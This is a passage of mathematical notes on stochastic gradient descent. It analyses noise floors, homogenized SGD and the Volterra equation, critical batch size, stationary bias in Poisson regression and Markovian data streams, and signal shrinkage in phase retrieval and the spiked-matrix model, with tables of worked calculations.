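The notes prove that the loss of a single run converges to this curve as d grows, uniformly over any fixed time interval. This happens because each step changes the loss by a systematic amount and a random amount, both of order 1/d. Over d steps, the systematic changes add up to order 1, while the random changes partly cancel and add up to order 1/√d.

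The learning rate controls both how fast the loss falls and the level at which it stops falling. The table gives the values for σ² = 1 (own calculation).

| Step constant γ | Decay rate γ(2 − γ) | Excess loss at the floor | Cosine alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 9.50 | 0.22 |

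The decay is fastest at γ = 1, and the floor rises with γ throughout. A step constant above 1 is therefore a poor choice for long runs, because 2 − γ gives the same decay rate with a lower floor. For example, the floor at γ = 0.5 is one ninth of the floor at γ = 1.5. Below 1, a larger γ speeds up the decay but raises the floor, so the best choice depends on the amount of data. Starting from zero weights with σ² = 1, the best fixed γ is about 0.18 after 10d samples, with an excess loss of 0.066, and about 0.03 after 100d samples, with an excess loss of 0.009 (own calculation).

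*Convex Quadratics IV* illustrates the trade-off with simulations that use d = 400, σ = 0.1, zero initial weights and γ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The predicted floors are 0.0017, 0.005 and 0.015, against an initial excess loss of 0.5. Because the label noise is so small, the floor becomes visible only after the loss has fallen far below its initial value.

With more label noise, the loss can stay constant while the model learns. At γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the loss at zero weights is 1, which is also the stationary loss, and the limiting curve is flat. The signal component rises as m = 1 − e^(−t) and the residual variance as r² = 1 − e^(−2t), so the growing signal lowers the loss by exactly as much as the growing variance raises it. By t = 3, the model has learned 95% of the signal (own calculation).

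Without label noise there is no floor, but multiplicative noise still produces residual variance during training. At γ = 1 and σ² = 0, r² rises from zero to a peak of 0.25 at t = 0.69, when the model has learned half the signal, and then falls back to zero (own calculation).

### Correlated inputs and homogenized SGD

If the inputs have covariance H, how fast the loss falls depends on which eigenvectors of H carry the error. Homogenized SGD is a continuous-time process that handles all of them together:

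dX = −γ∇L(X) dt + γ√(2L(X)H/d) dW.

Here W is a d-dimensional Brownian motion, the continuous analogue of a random walk. The first term is gradient descent on the expected loss. The second adds random motion in proportion to the current loss, with more in directions where the inputs vary more. The true gradient noise also has a component along the current gradient, but the process omits it because a component in one direction out of d adds only order 1/d to the loss.

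Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, prove that this process and online SGD agree on every quadratic function of the weights, including the loss and the squared length, up to an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. The inputs need not be Gaussian and can be, for example, linear mixtures of independent coordinates with light tails. The theorem requires the largest eigenvalue of H to stay bounded as d grows, and applies to runs of up to order d·log d steps. The weight vectors themselves differ because the two processes use different random numbers.

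Earlier diffusion models of SGD assumed a vanishing learning rate in a fixed dimension. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, point out that the noise disappears in this limit, leaving only gradient descent. Their approximation improves as the dimension grows with the learning rate γ held fixed, so the noise remains. Their proof covers repeated sampling from a finite dataset, and Collins–Woodfin and Paquette extended it to streaming data. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the method to a simple model that is not linear in its weights.

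The mean of homogenized SGD follows noiseless gradient descent exactly, because the gradient is linear and the noise has mean zero. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (Paquette et al.) concludes that gradient noise can only raise the expected loss in least squares, relative to noiseless training. This holds for any convex measure of test error, even if the test data come from a different distribution.

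### The Volterra equation

The expected loss Ψ under homogenized SGD satisfies a closed equation of the Volterra type, meaning that its present value depends on an integral over its past:

Ψ(t) = F(γt) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) Ψ(s) ds, where K(t) = (γ²/d) · Tr(H² e^(−2γHt)).

F(γt) is the loss that noiseless gradient descent would have at time t. The integral adds the effect of past noise. At time s, the gradient noise raised the loss by an amount proportional to Ψ(s), and K(t − s) is the fraction that remains at time t. The effect of noise decays quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so K depends on all the eigenvalues.

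The floor depends on much less. Integrating K over all time gives γλ̄/2, where λ̄ = Tr H/d is the mean eigenvalue. One unit of loss that persists for a unit of time thus leads to γλ̄/2 units of later loss. Once Ψ has settled, F has fallen to ½σ² and the equation reduces to

Ψ(∞) = ½σ² + (γλ̄/2) · Ψ(∞),

which gives an excess loss of

γλ̄σ² / (2(2 − γλ̄)), for γ < 2/λ̄.

With γ = λ̄ = σ² = 1, the label noise contributes a loss of ½. Gradient noise from that loss adds ¼, gradient noise from that ¼ adds ⅛, and so on. The total is 1, as in the uncorrelated case. If γλ̄ is 2 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the loss grows without bound.

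SGD is stable only for learning rates below 2/(λ̄d), or 2/Tr H, whereas noiseless gradient descent only requires a rate below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H. In high dimension the trace is usually much larger than λmax, so noise makes SGD unstable at learning rates well below the limit for noiseless gradient descent.

This floor comes from letting d grow first and training time afterwards, since the comparison theorem covers only a limited time. For Gaussian inputs, an exact calculation at finite d confirms it. The excess loss in the stationary distribution is

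(σ²/2) · κ/(1 − κ), with κ = Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ),

and the weights are stable when every denominator is positive and κ is below 1 (own calculation). With all eigenvalues equal to 1, this is the formula for V/2. With B = 1, η = γ/d and bounded eigenvalues, κ tends to γλ̄/2, which gives the Volterra floor.

Two problems can have the same floor but very different training times. Suppose half of H's eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, so λ̄ = 1. At γ = 1 the floor is the same as for uncorrelated inputs, but the loss approaches it at a rate of 0.19 instead of 1 (own calculation). A slowly falling loss can therefore still be far above its floor after many multiples of d samples.

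*Convex Quadratics IV* tests the Volterra curve with σ = 0.1, zero initial weights, and inputs that have eigenvalues i/d for i = 1 to d and randomly rotated eigenvectors. At d = 512, the curve followed the median of the simulated runs for γ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, during the decay and at the floor. At γ = 1, the runs clustered more tightly around the curve as d rose from 50 to 3,200. Since λ̄ is about ½, the formula gives floors of 0.0007, 0.0017 and 0.003 for these three values of γ, and SGD is stable up to γ = 4 (own calculation).

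These tests use data that satisfy the theory's assumptions by construction. Paquette and colleagues also tested the theory on CIFAR-5M images, training a linear classifier to tell cars from planes using 6,000 random nonlinear features of each image. The predicted loss matched single runs of SGD, both on finite datasets of 4,000 to 40,000 images and on streamed images. Real images do not have Gaussian features, so the agreement suggests that the covariance matters most for the loss. Their derivation for the streaming case was heuristic at the time.

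### The critical batch size

With batches of B samples, the noise kernel K shrinks by a factor B, and the noise-related limit on γ rises to 2B/λ̄. The curvature-related limit stays at 2d/λmax. *Convex Quadratics IV* equates the two to estimate the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop reducing the number of steps:

B_crit = dλ̄/λmax = Tr H/λmax.

This ratio is roughly the number of directions with curvature comparable to the largest. It equals d for uncorrelated inputs and can be much smaller for correlated ones. A single strongly dominant direction makes it small, because that direction limits the learning rate no matter how well the batch averages out the noise.

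The argument is informal, but a simulation in the notes shows the predicted change. It used the same family of eigenvalues with d = 1,024, for which B_crit is about 512, and a learning rate one eighth of the smaller of the two limits. The number of updates needed to reach an excess loss of 0.003 fell in proportion to 1/B up to the critical batch size, then levelled off at the value for gradient descent on the exact expected loss. For batches below 512, the floor at these settings is about 0.0007 (own calculation), well under the target, so the experiment measured how fast the loss fell, not the height of the floor.

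For uncorrelated inputs, the exact stability limit is 2B/(d + B + 1), so the transition is gradual. The limit is close to 2B/d when B is much smaller than d and close to 2 when B is much larger, but at B = d it is about 1, half of what either approximation gives.

Critical batch size can also mean the largest batch that doesn't worsen the final loss when the total number of samples is fixed. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) finds that up to a critical size, the best achievable loss depends only on the product of batch size and number of steps. Below that size, larger batches can therefore reach the same loss in fewer steps with the same number of samples.

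How this limit grows with the data depends on the spectrum. Wang and colleagues study eigenvalues that fall as a power law, λⱼ proportional to j^(−q) with q > 1. Up to constant factors, the excess loss after k steps is

(ηk)^(−s) + σ²η/B,

where the exponent s is larger for targets that lie mostly in steep directions. The first term is signal not yet learned and the second is the noise floor. With D samples in total, k = D/B, so the loss depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. The best ratio is of order D^(−s/(s+1)). Since stability limits η to a constant, B can grow to order D^(s/(s+1)) before this ratio is out of reach. For s = 1, a hundred times more data allows batches ten times larger.

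This is consistent with the formula Tr H/λmax, which for such a spectrum is a constant independent of D, because the formula assumes a learning rate near the stability limit. With a lot of data, the best learning rate for small batches is far below that limit, which leaves room to raise the learning rate and the batch size together. The same thing happens with uncorrelated inputs, where a lower γ postpones the failure of proportional scaling.

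### Infinitely many directions

A power-law spectrum with q > 1 has a finite trace even in infinite dimension, so the learning rate can stay fixed instead of shrinking like 1/d. The loss then has a finite floor, but the squared weight error may not.

In every direction with positive curvature, the stationary weight variance is at least η/(2B) times the effective noise, and in flat directions it is close to this bound. The stationary excess loss is finite because it weights these variances by the eigenvalues, whose sum is finite. The stationary squared weight error is their unweighted sum, which is infinite because infinitely many directions have variances near the bound (own calculation). At any finite time the error is still finite, because flat directions take a long time to reach their stationary variance, but it keeps growing as flatter and flatter directions approach theirs.

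Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020), in *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed this in a simulation with d = 100,000, eigenvalues i^(−1.4) and a label noise variance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. At first, both the loss and the squared distance between the learned and true weights fell at the power-law rates that hold without label noise. Later, the loss levelled off at around the label noise variance, while the distance increased. They expect the distance to diverge in infinite dimension on theoretical grounds but do not prove it.

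In the simulation, the growth would eventually stop because d is finite. However, the smallest eigenvalue is 10⁻⁷, so at the learning rate of about 0.2, the flattest direction needs tens of millions of steps to approach its final variance (own calculation). The weights therefore effectively have no stationary distribution on the time scale of the experiment, even though the loss appears to have converged.

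They do prove an upper bound on the lowest expected excess loss reached so far. The bound is the sum of a term that falls as a power of the number of steps and a constant proportional to both the learning rate and the lowest reachable loss. If a linear model can fit the targets exactly, the constant is zero, and SGD converges at a power-law rate whose exponents depend on how the target and the inputs spread over the eigenvectors.

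### When label noise grows with dimension

These results all keep σ² fixed as d grows. In *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance*, Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He (2023) let σ² grow too, and track the individual weight errors over on the order of T steps. They assume that the covariance between coordinates varies smoothly with their position, as it does for neighboring points on a curve. Neighboring coordinates are then nearly identical, and the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to d.

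The outcome depends on the ratio σ²/(d²T):

- If the ratio goes to zero, the noise averages out and the weight errors follow a deterministic equation. The learning rate is of order 1/(dT).
- If it tends to a positive constant, the learning rate has the same order, but the errors follow a stochastic equation with both a pull toward the optimum and persistent noise.
- If it goes to infinity, the learning rate must be of order 1/(σ√T) to keep the errors finite. The pull toward the optimum is then negligible and the weights only diffuse.

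With smooth inputs and weight errors of constant size, the variance of the prediction error is of order d², so σ²/d² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The threshold compares this ratio with the number of samples T, and SGD learns essentially nothing once the ratio is much larger than T (own calculation).

The deterministic limit at low noise is compatible with a noise floor at fixed γ. The trace of the covariance is of order d, so SGD is stable only for learning rates up to order 1/d. A learning rate of order 1/(dT) is smaller by a factor of T, so its noise floor vanishes as T grows if σ² is fixed.

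## When gradient noise shifts the average weights

In linear regression on independent samples, individual SGD iterates miss the optimum, but their long-run average reaches it. This holds because the gradient is linear in the weights and the next sample is independent of them. If either condition fails, the average can settle away from the optimum.

### Zero average gradient

Write one SGD step as w_new = w − η(∇L(w) + ξ), with learning rate η and gradient noise ξ. In the stationary distribution, w_new and w have the same mean. If the next sample is independent of the current weights, ξ averages to zero, and averaging both sides leaves

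E[∇L(w)] = 0.

For a quadratic loss, the average weights equal the optimum, E[w] = w*, at every learning rate for which the stationary distribution has a finite mean, even if the noise is skewed or grows with the error.

If the loss is not quadratic, its curvature varies. Suppose the curvature increases from left to right through the optimum. The slope is then steeper at a distance δ to the right of the optimum than at the same distance to the left. A weight that spent equal time at both points would move left on average, so the mean shifts left, toward the flatter side, until the average gradient is zero.

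### The size of the shift

With one weight, let e = w − w*, and let h and k be the second and third derivatives of the loss at the optimum. Near the optimum the slope is about he + ½ke². Its average must be zero, so

E[e] ≈ −kV/(2h),

where V is the stationary weight variance. With several weights, the same expansion gives the stationary bias

b ≈ −½ H⁻¹ L‴[S].

Here S is the weight covariance from the balance equation, and L‴[S] is the vector whose i-th entry is Σⱼ,ₗ (∂³L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ∂wₗ) Sⱼₗ. For small steps, V is close to ηs²/(2h), where s² is the noise variance, so the bias for one weight is about −ηks²/(4h²). This bias doubles when the learning rate doubles, and using a batch of B samples divides it by B (own calculation).

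The formula agrees with the earlier example f(x) = x²/2 + a(sin x − x). The second derivative at zero is 1 and the third is −a, so the mean is about +aV/2, on the gentler right-hand side (own calculation). A non-quadratic loss does not always produce bias. If both the loss and the noise are symmetric around the optimum, the stationary distribution is too, and its mean equals the optimum.

In high dimension, L‴[S] can add up many small variances. Take a loss that near its optimum equals

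½(m − 1)² + ½r² + ½c(m − 1)r²,

with m the signal component and r² the residual weight variance. The last term makes the curvature in the orthogonal directions depend on the signal. The slope with respect to m is (m − 1) + ½c·r², and setting its average to zero gives E[m] = 1 − ½c·E[r²]. With c = 0.4 and r² = 0.25, the average signal is 0.95 (own calculation). In linear regression, c = 0.

### A worked example: Poisson regression

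Poisson regression models counts, such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in a minute. In the simplest version there is one parameter θ, the logarithm of the expected count. The loss for an observed count y is e^θ − yθ, up to a constant, and the SGD step is

θ_new = θ − η(e^θ − y).

Let the true log-rate be 0, so the counts y have mean 1 and variance 1. The expected loss, e^θ − θ, is smallest at θ = 0, where its second and third derivatives are both 1. The gradient noise, 1 − y, has variance 1 at every θ.

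At η = 0.1, the variance of θ is about η/2 = 0.05, and the formula gives a mean of about −0.025. This agrees with the stationarity condition, which here requires the mean of e^θ to be exactly 1. For a Gaussian with mean −0.025 and variance 0.05, the mean of e^θ is exp(−0.025 + 0.05/2) = 1. The bias is negative even without the approximation, because the exponential function is convex. If e^θ averages 1 while θ fluctuates, θ must average less than 0 (own calculation).

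The average of the fitted rates e^θ therefore equals the true rate, but the rate computed from the average θ is exp(−0.025) = 0.975, which is 2.5% too low. Averaging the predictions gives a different result from averaging the weights because the model is nonlinear.

The bias is small compared with the fluctuations. The typical error in θ is about 0.22. The noise floor is about 0.025, whereas the excess loss would be only 0.0003 (own calculation) if θ stayed fixed at its biased mean. The bias is hardly noticeable in the last iterate, but it matters when averaging the iterates to remove the fluctuations.

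This example illustrates the expansion but does not satisfy the assumptions of the theorem that justifies it. The theorem requires the curvature to stay between two positive constants, but here the curvature e^θ approaches zero as θ falls and grows without limit as θ rises.

### What the theorem covers

Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that the mean of the stationary distribution is w* + ηΔ, where Δ does not depend on η, with a remainder of order η². Earlier work had a remainder of order η^(3/2). Their assumptions are:

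- The expected loss is strongly convex and has five continuous derivatives, of which the second to fifth are bounded.
- The samples are independent, and the gradient noise averages to zero at any fixed weights.
- The gradients of individual samples satisfy a regularity condition, which holds, for example, if each sample's loss is convex with curvature below a common bound. The noise at the optimum has enough finite moments.
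- The noise covariance varies smoothly with the weights.

The theorem applies at fixed dimension as the learning rate goes to zero. It does not specify how the remainder grows with the number of weights, so it does not cover the regime in which d grows while γ = ηd stays constant. The calculation with m and r² shows why a bias can survive in that regime, but a proof requires the high-dimensional methods.

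A typical iterate lies at a distance of order √η from the optimum, while the mean iterate lies within order η. Since the excess loss scales with squared distance, halving the learning rate should halve the limiting excess loss of the iterates and quarter that of their average. Dieuleveut and colleagues tested this on simulated logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 4 and 12 weights and 10 million observations. When they halved the learning rate, the limiting excess loss fell by a factor of roughly 2 without averaging and roughly 4 with it. The logistic loss is strongly convex only on a bounded region, so the scaling held somewhat beyond the strict assumptions, though they tested it only in low dimension.

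### The next term in the expansion

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the expansion to

E[w] = w* + ηΔ₁ + η²Δ₂ + a remainder of order η^(5/2),

and show how to calculate both coefficients. They treat the sequence of weights as a nonlinear time series, but the samples are still independent. The loss must still be strongly convex, with smoothness conditions on the moments of the gradient. Their noise condition is weaker, because it limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights on average across samples, not for every sample. Unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones, can satisfy it.

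For one weight, the first-order term of Dieuleveut and colleagues is −ηks²/(4h²), the same as in the derivation above. The formula printed in their theorem lacks the factor −½, but an intermediate step of their proof implies it.

The first-order term depends on the noise only through its variance at the optimum. The second-order term also depends on the skewness of the noise and on how its variance changes with the weight. Skewed noise can therefore cause bias even if the loss is symmetric. It gives the stationary distribution a longer tail on one side, and if the slope rises faster than linearly with distance, the gradient pulls that tail back disproportionately strongly, which moves the mean toward the other side. Every part of the second-order term contains a third or higher derivative of the loss, so the term is zero for a quadratic loss, whatever the noise (own calculation).

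The one-weight formula gives a second-order term of about −0.118η² for the Poisson example, which again falls outside the formula's assumptions. At η = 0.1, this term moves the predicted mean from −0.025 to −0.026, so the first-order formula is accurate to about 5% (own calculation).

Li and colleagues also prove that, from any starting point, the average of the iterates becomes Gaussian around the stationary mean. A confidence interval built from that average therefore covers the stationary mean, which may not be the optimum. In the Poisson example, a 95% interval from n samples has a half-width of about 1.96/√n. After about 5,600 samples, the half-width equals the bias, and half of the intervals miss the true value. As n grows further, nearly all of them miss it (own calculation).

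### Correlated streams

In many data streams, the samples are not independent. Successive sensor readings resemble each other, as do successive video frames. Each update moves the weights toward fitting the latest sample, so if that sample is informative about the next one, the weights are too. In the stationary distribution, the average gradient on the incoming samples is still zero, but it no longer equals the average of ∇L(w).

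This can produce bias even in linear regression. With one weight, the gradient on a sample has the form ae − g. The factor a is the squared input, e is the weight error, and g averages to zero over the population. Stationarity requires E[ae] = 0, which splits into E[a]E[e] + Cov(a, e) = 0. Hence

E[e] = −Cov(a, e)/E[a].

The covariance is zero when samples are independent, so the average weight equals the optimum. If the samples are dependent, the weight tends to be on one side of the optimum when steep samples arrive and on the other side when shallow ones arrive.

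In this example, the stream has two equally common kinds of sample, one with input 1 and target 1 and the other with input 2 and target −½. A weight of 1 fits the first kind exactly, and −¼ fits the second. The population optimum is 0 because the second kind has four times the curvature and so counts four times as much. Each sample is the same kind as the previous one with some probability and the other kind otherwise. The table gives the exact stationary mean of the weight (own calculation).

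| Probability of repeating | Mean at η = 0.001 | Mean at η = 0.01 | Mean at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.0059 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 0.0024 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

When runs of the same kind are very long, SGD fits each kind in turn. The weight then spends half its time near 1 and half near −¼, so its mean approaches 0.375, which gives both kinds equal influence regardless of their curvature. If the samples tend to alternate between kinds, the bias has the opposite sign. With a repeat probability of 0.1 and η = 0.1, the mean is −0.029 (own calculation).

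Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, prove the general result for updates that are linear in the weights, including SGD on a quadratic loss. Their samples come from a Markov chain, so each sample's distribution depends only on the sample before it. They show that the bias equals a constant vector times the learning rate, plus higher-order terms. Because this is an equality rather than an upper bound, the bias is nonzero at small enough learning rates whenever that vector is nonzero.

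The constant depends on how quickly the chain's state becomes independent of its past. For reversible chains, which behave the same forward and backward in time, Huo and colleagues bound it by a multiple of (1 − g)/g. Here g is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the dependence fades and equals 1 for independent samples. The bias is therefore roughly proportional to the mixing time, the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of where it started. In the two-sample stream with repeat probability p of at least ½, the gap is 2(1 − p), and for small η the mean is exactly 0.6η(1 − g)/g (own calculation).

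Their theorem requires the product of the learning rate η and the mixing time to be small. The table shows how the bias behaves when this condition fails. At a repeat probability of 0.75, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the bias almost ninefold, but at 0.99 the same cut only halves the bias. Using only every c-th sample cuts the mixing time and the bias by about a factor of c, but Huo and colleagues point out that this has essentially the same overall effect as dividing the learning rate by c.

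They also assume bounded data. This assumption matters because, with the repeated Gaussian inputs described earlier, the stationary error has no finite mean, so its bias is undefined.

#### When correlation is harmless

Correlated inputs alone do not shift the average weights. Huo and colleagues show that the bias is zero if a sample's gradient at the optimum has mean zero given the next sample. Least squares meets this condition even with correlated inputs, provided the label noise is independent across samples and independent of the inputs. The average weights for the earlier sections' regression model, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + z, therefore stay correct on a stream of bounded, correlated inputs.

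Even correlation within the label noise makes no difference, as long as the noise is independent of the inputs. Each step is

e_new = (I − ηxxᵀ)e + ηxz,

so once SGD has forgotten its starting point, the error is a sum of past label errors with coefficients that depend only on the inputs. If the label errors average to zero for every input sequence, so does the weight error (own calculation). The two-sample stream is different because the input determines the residual at the optimum: it is always 1 for input 1 and −½ for input 2. The linear model is wrong in a systematic way, and the order of the samples turns this misfit into bias.

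Huo and colleagues tested both cases in a regression with two weights, using 100 million samples whose inputs came from a Markov chain on a square. With independent label noise, the averaged weights kept approaching the optimum at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Huo and colleagues then replaced the noise with the sign of the sum of the two inputs, which no linear model can fit, and the error of the averaged weights levelled off at a value proportional to the learning rate.

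Another experiment applied random linear updates to four weights, driven by an eight-state chain, and varied how fast the chain mixed without changing how often each state occurred. Faster mixing gave a smaller final error, and with independent draws the error kept falling toward zero. Since the population and the optimum were the same throughout, only the order of the data can explain the difference.

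## How residual variance shrinks the learned signal in nonlinear regression

In a fixed dimension, the stationary bias vanishes as the learning rate η goes to zero. With η = γ/d, the learning rate also goes to zero as the dimension d grows, but the bias can stay the same size because the number of fluctuating weights contributing to it grows as fast as each contribution shrinks.

Phase retrieval is a nonlinear regression problem simple enough for us to calculate this effect exactly. Its name comes from problems such as X-ray crystallography, where a detector records a wave's intensity but not its phase. The target is y = ⟨w*, x⟩² + z, with standard Gaussian inputs, w* of length 1 and label noise z of variance σ², and the model predicts ⟨w, x⟩². Because of the square, w* and −w* fit the data equally well, so the formulas below take m to be positive.

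Near the optimum, each orthogonal weight fluctuates with a variance of about ησ²/2 and lowers the average signal by half that, ησ²/4. With d = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, one weight lowers the signal by 0.000025. The contributions all have the same sign because they depend on squared errors, so together the 999 orthogonal weights lower the signal by 0.025. With a million weights, each contribution is a thousand times smaller and the total is the same (own calculation).

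This estimate holds only for small γ. At γ = 0.1, the actual loss of signal is 0.065, and finding it requires the equations for m and r².

### The population corrector

To follow a statistic u(w), such as m or r², expand it to second order over one SGD step. The average change over d steps, which make up one unit of time, is

−γ⟨∇L, ∇u⟩ + (γ²/2d) · tr(C ∇²u),

where C is the covariance of the gradient noise and ∇²u is the matrix of second derivatives of u. The first term is the change under noiseless gradient descent. Ben Arous and colleagues call the second term the population corrector.

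This is the noise correction mentioned earlier. It matters only at learning rates of order 1/d and affects r² but not m. It equals γ² times the average noise variance per orthogonal direction, which does not shrink as d grows.

The theorem has two conditions. The first limits the derivatives of the statistics and the moments of the gradient noise, but only at weights where the statistics are bounded, and it allows noise vectors of length √d. The restriction to bounded statistics matters for phase retrieval, where the gradient grows like the cube of the weights and so violates the global bounds that many convergence proofs assume. The second condition requires both terms to converge to functions of the statistics alone. Under these conditions, the statistics follow a closed system of differential equations over any fixed time interval. The system can contain random terms, but in all the paper's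 examples these vanish for the natural choice of statistics.

For linear regression the equations are

dm/dt = γ(1 − m),
dr²/dt = −2γr² + γ²[(1 − m)² + r² + σ²].

The equation for m does not contain r², so m goes to 1, and r² goes to the floor derived earlier, γσ²/(2 − γ). Jagannath, Jones-McCormick and Sarangian obtain the same fixed point in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD: Momentum and Adaptive Step-Sizes* (2025).

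### Phase retrieval

Rangriz gives the equations for m and r² for a general function of ⟨w*, x⟩, and Jagannath and colleagues evaluate them for the square function. Both papers omit the factor of one half from the loss, so their step constant c equals γ/2.

Write a = ⟨w*, x⟩ and u = ⟨w, x⟩ = ma + rb, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. The gradient on one sample is 2(u² − a² − z)u·x. Its expected component along w* is 2(E[u³a] − E[ua³]). The two expectations are 3m(m² + r²) and 3m, so

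dm/dt = 6γm(1 − m² − r²).

The same method gives the first term for r², and the corrector adds the second:

dr²/dt = −4γr²(3R² − 1) + 4γ²(P + σ²R²),

where R² = m² + r² is the squared length of the weights, and P = E[u²(u² − a²)²] = 15R⁶ − 6R⁴ + 3R² + 12m²(1 − 2R²).

In nonlinear regression, the equation for the learned signal m includes the residual variance r². A nonzero m is stationary only where m² + r² = 1, so any residual variance lowers it. The model's average prediction is m² + r² and the average target is 1. Residual variance makes the predictions too large on average, and the gradient reduces m until the averages match. In linear regression, r² does not appear in the equation for m because the errors from the orthogonal weights average to zero.

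On the curve m² + r² = 1, P simplifies to 12r², and the second equation becomes

dr²/dt = −8γr² + 4γ²(12r² + σ²).

Setting this to zero gives

r² = γσ²/(2 − 12γ), m² = 1 − r².

The excess loss is 2r² = γσ²/(1 − 6γ). Since the weights have length 1, m is also their cosine alignment. The table shows the solution for σ² = 1. The last column gives the rate, per d samples, at which small deviations from this solution decay (own calculation).

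| Step constant γ | r² | m | Excess loss | Slowest decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.023 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.152 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 1.73 | unstable |

At γ = 0.15 the model is no better than one that always predicts zero, which also has an excess loss of 1.5. Linear regression at the same step constant and label noise has r² = 0.08 and m = 1. Phase retrieval is more sensitive because its multiplicative noise is stronger. It adds 12r² to the corrector's bracket, while linear regression adds only r².

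At a given r², SGD's reduced signal, m² = 1 − r², minimises the expected loss. With r² = 0.125, raising m from 0.935 to its population value of 1 would increase the excess loss from 0.25 to 0.27. But once averaging removes the residual variance, the reduced signal is no longer optimal. At γ = 0.1, the long-run average of the weights is 0.935·w*, which points in the right direction but is 6.5% too short, giving an excess loss of 0.023. In linear regression, the long-run average would have no excess loss (own calculation).

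Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, studied a version that rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step. The stationary solution already has length 1, so rescaling doesn't change it, and they derived the same excess loss, γσ²/(1 − 6γ). In simulations with d = 3,000, the loss averaged over runs agreed well with their limiting equation.

### Losing the signal at large steps

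Jagannath and colleagues state the nonzero solution for c < 1/12, or γ < 1/6. That keeps r² positive, but m² must be positive too, which requires

γ < 2/(12 + σ²).

The same threshold appears in Rangriz's analysis of random starts. It approaches 1/6 as σ² goes to zero, and more label noise lowers it to 0.154 at σ² = 1 and 0.095 at σ² = 9.

A stationary solution is only useful if nearby weights return to it. Linearising the two equations gives two conditions for this, γ < 1/6 and

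γ(12 + σ² + 24r²) < 5.

For σ² = 1, the second condition fails at γ = 5/33 (about 0.1515), where m is still 0.41. This is slightly below the γ at which m would have reached zero. Above 5/33, small deviations spiral outward and the equations have no stable fixed point, so the weights either keep oscillating or grow without bound. For σ² above 4, the solution stays stable up to the threshold, and m falls continuously to zero (own calculation).

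Adding momentum without changing the learning rate makes the problem worse. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Jagannath and colleagues prove that in the limit this is equivalent to plain SGD with a learning rate of γ/(1 − β), apart from a change in time scale. At β = 0.9, the thresholds for γ are therefore ten times lower. SGD with momentum can reach the same floor as plain SGD, but only if the user lowers the learning rate to compensate.

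### Other nonlinear models

Residual variance does not shrink the signal in every nonlinear model. For a target f(⟨w*, x⟩) plus noise, m settles where the slope of the expected loss with respect to m is zero at the current r². Expanding this condition for small r² gives

m ≈ 1 − (3/2) · E[a f′(a) f″(a)] / E[a² f′(a)²] · r².

For f(x) = x² the coefficient of r² is −½, as above, and for f(x) = x³ it is −0.6. The coefficient is positive for functions that flatten out at large inputs, such as the error function f(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For this function, the exact condition is m² = (1 + r²)(1 + 2r²), so r² = 0.125 gives m = 1.19. Random errors in the argument flatten the average response, and a larger signal component compensates (own calculation). In general, residual variance moves m away from 1, and the shape of the function determines the direction.

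How large a step the model tolerates also depends strongly on the function. Jagannath and colleagues consider f(x) = xᵏ and let the label noise go to zero after d has gone to infinity. The population optimum is then a fixed point, but it is only stable for

γ < (2/k²) · (2k − 3)!!/(4k − 5)!!,

where n!! is the product of every second integer from n down to 1, and (−1)!! is 1. The limit is 2 for a linear model, 1/6 for the square, 0.0063 for the cube and 0.00018 for the fourth power. High powers turn moderately large inputs into very large gradients, so the corrector overwhelms the pull toward the optimum unless the steps are tiny.

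They also analyse a variant that divides each gradient by its length, so every step has length c/√d. For any strictly increasing f, again with vanishing label noise, m goes to exactly 1 and r² to πc²/8. For phase retrieval, the signal falls short of the optimum by about (3/8)r³, compared with r²/2 for plain SGD at the same small r². In simulations with d = 10,000, plain SGD needed a step constant ten times smaller than this variant for the square and a hundred times smaller for the cube.

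The price is a floor even on noiseless data, because normalised gradients keep their length near the optimum and the weights never stop moving.

### The spiked matrix

The spiked-matrix model shows the loss of signal in its simplest form. Each sample is a d × d matrix

Y = λvvᵀ + W,

where v is an unknown unit vector, λ sets the signal strength, and the entries of W are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to find v by fitting xxᵀ to the samples. Ben Arous and colleagues use the squared error without a factor one half, and a learning rate of c/d, so c again equals γ/2. With m the component of x along v and r² the squared length of the rest, and with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by c/d, their equations are

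dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²),
dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c).

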